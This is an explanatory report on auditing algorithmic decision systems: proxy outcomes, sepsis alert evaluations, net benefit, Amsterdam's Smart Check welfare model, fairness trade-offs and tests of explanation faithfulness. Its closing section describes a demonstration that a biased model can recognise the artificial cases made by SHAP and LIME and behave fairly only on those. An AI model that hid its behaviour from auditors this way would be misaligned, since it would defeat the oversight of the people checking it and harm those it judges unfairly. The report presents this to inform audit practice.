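A model can score well on every measure above and still select the wrong people if the organisation chose the wrong outcome to predict.

*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a 2019 study of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of how much help the patient needed. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

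The researchers found the problem by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' health. A test against the following year's bills would have missed it because the algorithm predicted bills well. Comparing error rates between groups would not have been enough either if the test still defined errors by cost. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to name each proxy (a recorded quantity that stands in for the real goal) and explain why it represents that goal. A deployer can also collect a more direct measure of the goal for a sample of people and check whether selecting by that measure would pick the same people as the model.

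### Outcomes nobody recorded

Calculating sensitivity requires a count of the false negatives, which is often impossible to get. A lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. In the welfare example, the department investigates only the claims that its model flags, so it can calculate the predictive value but doesn't know how much fraud it is missing.

Suppose the model flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims and investigators find 200 frauds among them. The model's sensitivity is 100% if the other 9,000 claims are all honest but only 20% if they contain 800 frauds, and the department's records would look the same in both cases.

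Investigating a random sample of the unflagged claims would narrow this down. If 10 claims in a sample of 450 were fraudulent, the department could estimate that 200 of the 9,000 were, for a sensitivity of about 50%. With a sample that small, the true figure could be roughly 35% to 70%. Sampling also puts people through an investigation without any reason to suspect them, so the department should at least keep paying them while it checks.

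In hospitals the gap is less obvious, because every patient has a record. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody recognised were recorded as not having it. If the model flagged one of these patients, that counted as a false alarm, and if it missed the sepsis too, that counted as a correct result. A test like this gives a model a better score when it misses the same cases as the doctors.

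Once a model is in use, its alerts can also change the outcomes used to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis and the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that recorded sepsis rates were similar to those in earlier years. An alert like Stanford's can have the opposite effect: if it leads staff to prevent an emergency, it looks like a false alarm in the record. Running a model first without showing staff its alerts, as Dutta and colleagues did, avoids both distortions.

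### Accurate predictions that change nothing

An alert helps a patient only if it leads someone to do something useful that they would not have done otherwise. In the 2021 Michigan study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. They made up 7% of patients with sepsis, or about 5 per 1,000 hospital stays. Most of the model's other correct alerts were for patients doctors were already treating.

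Accuracy tests can't show whether patients do better, so researchers have to compare what happens to patients with and without the system. Dutta and colleagues note that thousands of sepsis models have been published but relatively few studies show a clinical effect. They know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model improves outcomes, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. They doubt the effect is that large because the study identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff who are watching for sepsis record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve.

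*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) evaluates a supplier's model for children in two emergency departments, comparing about 268,000 visits before the alert was introduced with 331,000 afterwards. The model predicted less well than the supplier had reported. Even so, children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner, and the average wait for antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance. Before the alert, 45 of 741 children with sepsis died within 30 days, compared with 52 of 1,114 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Recorded sepsis also became more common, so the later group may have included milder cases.

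These results suggest that a mediocre model with a good response routine can speed up care. They also show that a study of deaths has to be very large, since roughly 600,000 visits yielded fewer than 100 deaths to compare.

### Putting a price on errors

Net benefit is a measure that takes account of how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. For n patients and a threshold probability t, the formula is

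net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

The decision threshold, t, determines how much weight the harm of a false positive gets relative to the benefit of a true positive. The ratio is t/(1 − t). A doctor who operates whenever the risk of cancer is at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. The doctor is therefore treating the harm of an unnecessary operation as 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, of the benefit of a necessary one.

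Of the 894 women in the ADNEX test, 434 had cancer. At the 10% threshold, the model correctly flagged 414 of them and wrongly flagged 164 women with benign tumours. Its net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.443. Giving every woman the more extensive surgery would find all 434 cancers but also subject 460 women to it needlessly, for a net benefit of 0.428. Operating on nobody has a net benefit of zero. Compared with operating on everyone, the model misses 20 cancers but spares 296 women needless extensive surgery. Its net benefit is higher because, at this threshold, sparing 296 women counts as much as finding about 33 cancers.

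The more accurate model can lead to the wrong decision here. If 100 women each have a 20% risk of cancer, all of them should have the surgery at a 10% threshold. A model that flags them all is right about only 20, while a faulty model that puts their risk at 5% flags none and is right about 80. The first model still has the higher net benefit. A 10% threshold counts each false alarm as one-ninth of a cancer found, so its 80 false alarms offset only about 9 of the 20 cancers it finds.

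Clinicians from several countries weighed false alarms against missed cases differently, suggesting thresholds for ADNEX that ranged from 5% to 40%. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend plotting net benefit across the whole range of reasonable thresholds, which they call decision curve analysis. If a model has a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one throughout that range, it is useful whichever of these thresholds a clinician chooses. Dutta and colleagues found that version 2 of the sepsis model offered a benefit only at low thresholds, which make sense when a false alarm does much less harm than a missed case.

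By the same calculation, the 2021 alert, with its 22 correct and 159 false alerts per 1,000 stays, is better than no alert if catching one case is worth more than about 7 wasted checks. If a case is worth more than about 18, checking every patient is better. Even this range favors the alert, because it counts cases the doctors were already treating. If only the 5 patients without timely antibiotics count as catches and the other 176 alerts count as wasted checks, each catch has to be worth about 35 wasted checks before the alert is better than nothing.

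## How errors fall on different groups: the Amsterdam welfare test

Net benefit, like accuracy, adds up errors across everyone a system judges, so an assessor also needs separate error counts for each group. Outsiders seldom see these counts. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of the systems public bodies use.

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. It later gave the code, documents and error counts to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. The city both developed and deployed the model, and it had reason to be careful, because a national algorithm had recently contributed to false accusations of childcare benefits fraud against thousands of parents. Being investigated is also a burden in itself, since officials can demand bank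 statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may be delayed during the investigation.

### The model and its training data

Smart Check used 15 facts about an application to produce a risk score. These covered the applicant's address, housing situation, income, assets and earlier benefits, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which is designed to show people how each input changes the score. Smart Check labelled applications that scored above 0.56 "investigation-worthy", and an employee then checked whether the label was right.

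The model did not use gender, nationality or age as inputs. Leaving them out doesn't by itself prevent unequal treatment, because other inputs can stand in for them. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) gives the example of a school that drops nationality from its admissions model and still admits hardly any foreign applicants, because postcode is closely related to nationality. The city therefore had to compare the model's results between groups, using personal details that the model never received.

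The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which caseworkers had picked because the cases looked suspicious. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels involved subjective judgement, so a model trained on them could learn the caseworkers' prejudices along with their skill.

### Four measures and two verdicts

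Lighthouse Reports published error rates for the first version of the model, which are converted below to counts per 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Dutch nationality | Non-Dutch nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating (TP) | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, not worth investigating (FP) | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating (FN) | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, not worth investigating (TN) | 393 | 226 |

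The base rates are 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. Rates this high suggest the figures come from past investigations, not from ordinary applicants.

Four measures of unequal treatment follow from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
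| False positive share | FP / everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

The share of applicants flagged does not measure whether the flags were right. US hiring audits compare this kind of figure under the four-fifths rule. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that were wrong, or 100% minus the positive predictive value. Dutch applicants did worse on this measure because flags against them were more likely to be wrong.

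The last two measures are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, and Lighthouse Reports sometimes uses one name for the other. The false positive share divides wrong flags by the whole group, while the false positive rate divides them by the number of people in the group who should not have been flagged. Non-Dutch applicants had a false positive share 29% higher than Dutch applicants, but a false positive rate 70% higher. An applicant who had done nothing wrong would care most about the false positive rate.

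Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it saw as a measure of the model's efficiency that overlooked the effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because it requires the city to follow up only the flagged applications.

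Three of the four measures also rely on the caseworkers' labels, and a modest number of wrong labels could change a result. If caseworkers had been too harsh on 34 of the 354 non-Dutch applicants counted as correctly flagged, the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would be 39.7%. That measure, the only one on which Dutch applicants did worse, would then show no real difference between the groups.

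The law doesn't settle which measure to use. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, finds that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far these statistical measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

### Why the measures cannot all agree

A dispute over an American court tool had already exposed the same problem. COMPAS scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right, because the four quantities involved obey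 an identity:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity,

where p is the group's base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value. If two groups have the same predictive value and the same sensitivity but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

The Amsterdam figures fit the identity. For Dutch applicants, the predictive value is 60.4% and the sensitivity is 44.4% (209/470), so the right-hand side is 0.470/0.530 × 0.396/0.604 × 0.444, or about 0.26. For non-Dutch applicants, the predictive value is 66.7% and the sensitivity is 59.2%, so the right-hand side is 0.597/0.403 × 0.333/0.667 × 0.592, or about 0.44. These results match the published rates of 25.86% and 43.88%.

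The identity also helps explain why the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants was 1.70 times the Dutch rate. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.67, the model's higher sensitivity for non-Dutch applicants a factor of 1.33, and its higher predictive value for them a factor of 0.76. With these base rates, a model with equal sensitivity and equal predictive value for both groups would still have flagged blameless non-Dutch applicants about two-thirds more often than blameless Dutch applicants.

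Amsterdam's preferred measure, the false positive share, equals the false positive rate times (1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have different base rates, they can be equal on at most one of these measures, unless the model makes no false positives.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores. They set three requirements: scores must be calibrated within each group, people with the predicted outcome must get the same average score in both groups, and so must people without it. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and they can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement, so sending the applications back to caseworkers does not avoid the trade-off.

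The theorem rules out equality on every measure at once, but it allows all the gaps to shrink together. Lighthouse Reports overstates the result when it writes that reducing the gap on one measure will always increase it on another. Suppose a better model caught 90% of the cases worth investigating in each group, and wrongly flagged 5% of the remaining Dutch applicants and 6% of the remaining non-Dutch applicants. With the base rates unchanged, the gap in false positive rates would fall from 18 percentage points to 1, and the gap in false discovery rates from 6.3 points to 1.6. The gaps in the share flagged and the false positive share would narrow too. Trade-offs are hard to avoid when a team adjusts a model without making it predict better, which is roughly what Amsterdam did next.

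### A test without consequences, and a repair

Before using Smart Check on anyone, the city ran it on applications from between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, and their findings had no effect on the applicants. This design is sound because it shows how often flags are wrong without putting anyone's income at risk.

The first version failed. By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by journalists who worked with Lighthouse Reports.

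The city also tested its caseworkers, which deployers rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. The city needed this comparison to judge whether the model would make things better or worse.

The team then tried to repair the model by reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, 45 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled that way. Counting each of the 60 as 0.875 of a case, and each of the other 40 as about 1.19, lowers the labelled share of non-Western applicants to 52.5%. Giving labelled Western cases more weight and the other Western cases less raises the Western share to the same figure. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so inputs that act as proxies for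 nationality are less useful to the model.

Reweighting can make a model more or less accurate, depending on why the shares differed. If caseworkers had been harsher on non-Western applicants, reweighting removes some of their prejudice, but if those applicants did have more errors in their paperwork, it trains the model on a false pattern. It is impossible to tell from the training records which explanation is right.

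The repair worked by the city's measure, making the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. Internal tests also showed that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, could still be treated unfairly even if the figures for migrants as a whole were equal.

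### The live pilot

The city used the reweighted model on all new applications in a pilot that ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but started in April according to the city. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) reports from the city's final evaluation that Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them (26%). Before a flagged application was investigated, staff went through a checklist of six questions and could send it back for normal handling.

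The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations mostly increased, although the aim had been to reduce them, and that the model was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

The training data probably explain the excess of flags. Half the training cases were worth investigating, compared with only 7% of the population, so scores that were accurate probabilities for the training data would be far too high for the population. If the cases are otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would then correspond to a probability of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports point out that raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but they found no similarly simple explanation for the reversed bias.

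Chance may be part of the explanation. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women, a 22% higher rate of wrong flags for women would mean that 14.2% of women and 11.6% of men were wrongly flagged. With so few applicants, the 95% confidence interval for that 2.6-point gap runs from about −0.7 to 5.9 points, so there might be no real difference. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, accordingly calls the bias analysis inconclusive.

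The same platform contradicts the journalists on effectiveness. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and Çapkurt says the city found it more effective at selecting applications. The two sides may have counted at different points, one before staff applied the checklist and the other after. The accounts also differ on whether a comparison was possible. The Pulitzer Center article describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old procedure, which left nothing to compare it with.

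The city could have learned much of this without a live pilot. It could have scored the 2023 applications without acting on the results, as the Mass General Brigham hospitals did with their sepsis model, and had experts review the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest. The earlier test used the right method, but on older applications. A team that has repaired a model needs to repeat the test on new cases before the results affect anyone.

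In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as "Out of use" but still includes the city's pre-pilot claim that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

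### What the outside analysis could check

Data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the newsroom received only the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as, to the newsroom's knowledge, the first of its kind. Other audits could use the same approach, but the auditor has to trust the organisation being audited. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

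A bigger problem was that the city could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions stayed the same, but small gaps between groups deserve little weight. The totals also covered only one characteristic at a time, such as gender or citizenship, so they could not be used to answer de Zwart's question about migrant women.

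### Competing readings

Some of those involved think the process worked. The city tested for bias, published what it was doing and stopped before the model could affect many people. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, thinks any solution will take trial and error, and asks why AI should meet a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

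Opponents conclude that the city should never have built Smart Check. In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, the Participation Council, which included benefit recipients, advised the city to stop. It argued that processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and other inputs in response, and carried on. De Zwart told officials that the model unavoidably risked automating unequal treatment and that they had not shown it was needed.

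The pilot results can't show which of these views is right. They are good evidence against using this version of Smart Check, but they come from one weak model trained on unrepresentative cases, so they are weak evidence about what a better one could do. The opponents' case also doesn't depend on the pilot. If it is wrong to profile people who need welfare in order to catch a small number of errors, it would still be wrong if error rates were equal across groups. The defenders are right that testing exposed the problem, but the tests before the pilot had cleared the model for use on real applicants, and the people most affected had objected long before.

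The city also set a standard for continuing that no system could meet. Groot Wassink ended the project because he could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody ever can, and that the useful question is how much bias is acceptable. A workable test would require setting the largest tolerable gap in advance and collecting enough cases to detect it. On the assumptions above, an 80% chance of detecting a 2.6-point gap would require about 5,400 applications, more than three times as many as Amsterdam had. At the pilot's pace, de Koning's extra year would have supplied roughly the number of additional applications needed.

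Stopping Smart Check meant returning to caseworkers who, according to the city's analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said this was also a decision, since the old process has its own biases. The city promised a report on those biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

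## Explanation methods and how to test whether they are true to the model

Error counts by group can reveal that a model treats people unequally, but they don't show why it flagged a particular person. Explanations are meant to do that. A caseworker can use an explanation to check whether a flag is based on relevant information, and a developer can use one to find an input the model should not rely on. Both need the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes how the model behaved. An unfaithful explanation can be worse than none because it leads people to look for the problem in the wrong place.

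To get explanations, a developer can either build a model simple enough for people to read or build any model and use a second program to explain its outputs afterwards. Researchers call the second approach post-hoc explanation.

### Models simple enough to read

A scorecard is a short list of facts with points attached. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. An algorithm chose its items and points from data. Two or more prior arrests add a point, release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds another, and release at 40 or older takes one away. Two further items about arrests can add a point each. Someone released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 points, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. Someone released at 45 with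 the same record scores 0, which corresponds to a risk of 26.9%, and anyone can see from the scorecard that age accounts for the whole difference.

An explainable boosting machine is more flexible. It learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so its score has the form

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …,

where b is a constant, each single-input f is a curve, and the later terms cover selected pairs of inputs. A reader can inspect the curves as graphs and the pairs as heatmaps, as *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) explains. Amsterdam's Smart Check was a model of this type. The city still had to count errors by group to discover that it treated people unequally, so a readable model needs the same tests as any other.

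### Rudin's case and the replies

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use only interpretable models like these. She disputes developers' frequent claim that a black box, meaning a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow, predicts better. When the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and past arrests, she says, simple models often predict about as well. COMPAS, the American court tool, uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

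Rudin also argues that explanations added afterwards must sometimes be wrong, because one that reproduced the model's behaviour perfectly would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation disagrees with the model in a tenth of cases, users can't tell which cases those are. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while using different inputs. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race.

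Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 5% for a form with five entries. A judge who can read a model can also see what it leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Newer comparisons mostly support her on accuracy. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, tested six methods on 24 real datasets from areas such as credit and health. Explainable boosting machines had an average AUROC of 0.908, while the two black-box methods, which combine many decision trees, had averages of 0.908 and 0.909.

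However, the explainable boosting machines contained 2,278 table entries on average, while one of the black-box methods had only 1,674 end points in its trees. The entries form graphs, which makes them easier to read than one would expect from their number, but checking them all would take a lot of work. Three more compact methods needed only about 130 to 140 parts and had an AUROC of around 0.90. On these datasets, using a model short enough to check line by line lowered AUROC by about 0.01.

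No single interpretable method is best, so a team has to try several on its own data. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On the 79 datasets where the task was to sort cases into two classes, they found no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in predicting which method would do well.

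Some of Rudin's critics doubt that interpretable models are as easy to understand as she suggests. Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for understanding. A fully visible decision tree can be too large to follow, and a short formula doesn't help readers who don't understand its inputs. In an experiment that Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues report in *It's Just Not That Simple*, people did not understand interpretable models significantly better than black boxes.

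Sokol and Vogt also show that explanations added after a model is built can be exactly true. If a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan had the debt been $1,000 lower, anyone with access to the model can check this by rerunning it with the lower debt, however complicated the model is. Rudin's argument about fidelity therefore applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model, but not to every statement about what the model does.

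*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends imperfect explanations in scientific work, where they can suggest hypotheses that researchers then test by other means. This defence is much weaker for a refused loan, because nobody tests the explanation before the decision takes effect. It does apply when a developer is looking for faults in a model. Rudin describes an X-ray model that relied on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition, and she accepts that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this.

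Rudin's milder proposal is more useful to a deployer. It would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurately interpretable models perform the same task. A hospital or bank could put this requirement in a purchase contract, then decide whether any extra accuracy from the black box is worth giving up a model its staff can check.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

Shapley values are the standard way to explain a black-box model's scores on tabular data. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Applied to a model, they divide a prediction among the inputs, so they are a form of feature attribution.

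The method depends on a function v(S), the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. With d inputs in total, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The formula adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the output changes when input i arrives.

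Suppose a lender's model estimates the risk of default from two facts, high debt and a missed payment. It estimates 10% for applicants with neither, 30% for those with high debt only, 20% for those with a missed payment only, and 70% for those with both. An applicant has both, and the lender wants to know how much each contributed to the estimate.

One approach is to treat a missing input as if the applicant didn't have that problem. Then v is 10 with no inputs known, 30 with debt, 20 with the missed payment, and 70 with both. With two inputs, each order has a weight of ½, so the values are

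- high debt: ½(30 − 10) + ½(70 − 20) = 35 points
- missed payment: ½(20 − 10) + ½(70 − 30) = 25 points.

They add up to 60, the difference between this applicant's risk and the 10% reference, and debt appears to be the main reason.

The lender could instead fill in missing inputs from its other applicants. Suppose that 40 of every 100 applicants have neither problem, 40 have only high debt, and 20 have both. The average risk is 30%, so there are now 40 points to divide. If the lender draws a missing input from all applicants, v is 38 for debt (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70) and 50 for the missed payment (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 70). If it draws only from applicants who match on the known input, v is 43.3 for debt. It is 70 for the missed payment, because everyone who missed a payment also has high debt.

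| What a missing input means | High debt | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant doesn't have the problem | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| A value drawn from all applicants | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| A value drawn from applicants who match on the known input | 6.7 | 33.3 | 40 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, but the main reason changes from debt to the missed payment. Debt is common among these applicants, so it explains less about why this one is riskier than average.

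None of these assumptions is right for every purpose. The first two use the model's output for someone with a missed payment and low debt, although no such applicant exists in this example. The third avoids impossible applicants but can credit an input that the model ignores. If the model gave a risk of 70% to everyone with a missed payment and 10% to everyone else, the third would still give high debt 4 points, because people with high debt are more likely to have missed a payment. The same effect could badly mislead an auditor checking whether a model uses ethnicity.

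*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in this assumption, and none did best on every measure. Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, because it requires v for every set of inputs. A model with 31 inputs, like Stanford's deterioration score, has about 2.1 billion sets. Most software therefore estimates the values from a sample, which adds error.

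The scale used for the model's output also affects how important a cue appears. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gives an example in which two cues each support a prediction. Removing one cue lowers the probability p only from 0.989 to 0.943, so the cue looks unimportant. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), the same change is a large drop from 4.5 to 2.8. But in Delaunay's tests, using log-odds gave no consistent improvement on ordinary text. It was better for recovering rules in which either of two cues is enough, but worse for recovering rules that need both.

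### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. If the lender in the example refuses anyone with a risk above 40%, the applicant would have got the loan without the high debt (20%) or without the missed payment (30%). Both explanations are true, but the applicant can still change only the debt.

Such statements cover one case and assume that everything else stays the same, so they reveal little about how the model treats other people. Rudin adds that the numerically smallest change may not be the easiest for the person to make. Paying off $1,000 may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another, and the model may have no data on who can afford it.

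### Three tests that can disagree

An assessor can test an explanation by changing inputs and measuring how the model's output changes. Let s(x) be the model's score for the decision being explained, φ the list of attributions, and R the set of inputs that the explanation lists as important.

| Test | Formula | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Average over changes I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² | Lower |
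| Sufficiency | s(x) − s(x with only R kept) | Lower |
| Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(x with R removed) | Higher |

Infidelity measures how far the output change predicted by the attributions is from the actual change when the inputs are altered. The predicted change, φ·I, is the sum of each attribution multiplied by the change in its input. Sufficiency measures how much the model's score drops when it gets only the inputs named in the explanation, and comprehensiveness measures how much it drops when those inputs are removed.

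In the loan example, removing high debt lowers the risk by 50 points and removing the missed payment lowers it by 40. The first set of Shapley values, 35 and 25, is 15 points too low for each change, so its infidelity is 15², or 225. Attributions of 50 and 40 would have an infidelity of zero, but they add up to 90 points, not the 60 to be explained. No explanation can both add up to the correct total and predict each separate change here, because the two problems together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

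*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The proof uses a model with four yes-or-no inputs and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table shows how three explanations of that score perform.

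| Attributions | Inputs named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one test. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single input, but the two inputs it names produce a score of only 1 by themselves. A developer could choose any of the three and truthfully report that it did best on a published test of faithfulness. The example is artificial, so it shows that the ranking can change with the test, but not how often this happens.

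Shanklin and colleagues think the tests check different statements about the model, and that none is simply a bad measurement of faithfulness. A lender that names two inputs to explain a decision might mean that the decision depended on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they were enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. Attributions can also be predictions of how much the score would change if the inputs did, which the infidelity measure tests. An assessor therefore needs to work out how readers will interpret an explanation before choosing a test.

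### What a loan refusal settles

US lenders that refuse credit must tell the applicant the main reasons. Shanklin and colleagues use these notices to show how the setting limits which explanation methods are suitable. They examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. It groups related inputs into factors such as credit history, uses Shapley values to compare the applicant with an approved reference profile, and names the factors that contribute most to the difference.

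A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and it should help the applicant see where they fell short. Both purposes favour using someone who only just qualified as the reference. One method in the official guidance does this by using the average scores of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published example uses a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

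The setting does not determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 by themselves, and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice listing the two largest contributions names late payments and recent applications. But removing either factor in the combination would lower the log-odds by 4, more than removing either named factor. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

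Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone would solve that case but fail in another. Suppose the model applies a single penalty when either of two problems is present, and an applicant has both. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking shows no effect for either. The lender has to choose a ranking rule and defend it. At a minimum, a report on faithfulness should state which test and reference were used and why.

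An average result can also hide differences between groups. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six attribution methods on five fairly small language models, partly with pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". All six methods could produce explanations that were significantly less faithful for one gender than the other, even for models trained only on unbiased data. An assessor who counts errors by group should therefore test explanations by group too.

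### Explanations built to mislead

Most of these methods and tests delete or replace inputs, which creates cases unlike any real one. This makes the results less reliable, and dishonest developers can exploit it. Delaunay cites a 2020 demonstration that a biased model can hide its behaviour from SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, and from LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of a case. The model gives fair results on the artificial cases that the explanation software creates and unfair results on real ones. The demonstration shows that this is possible, but it is not evidence that developers do it.

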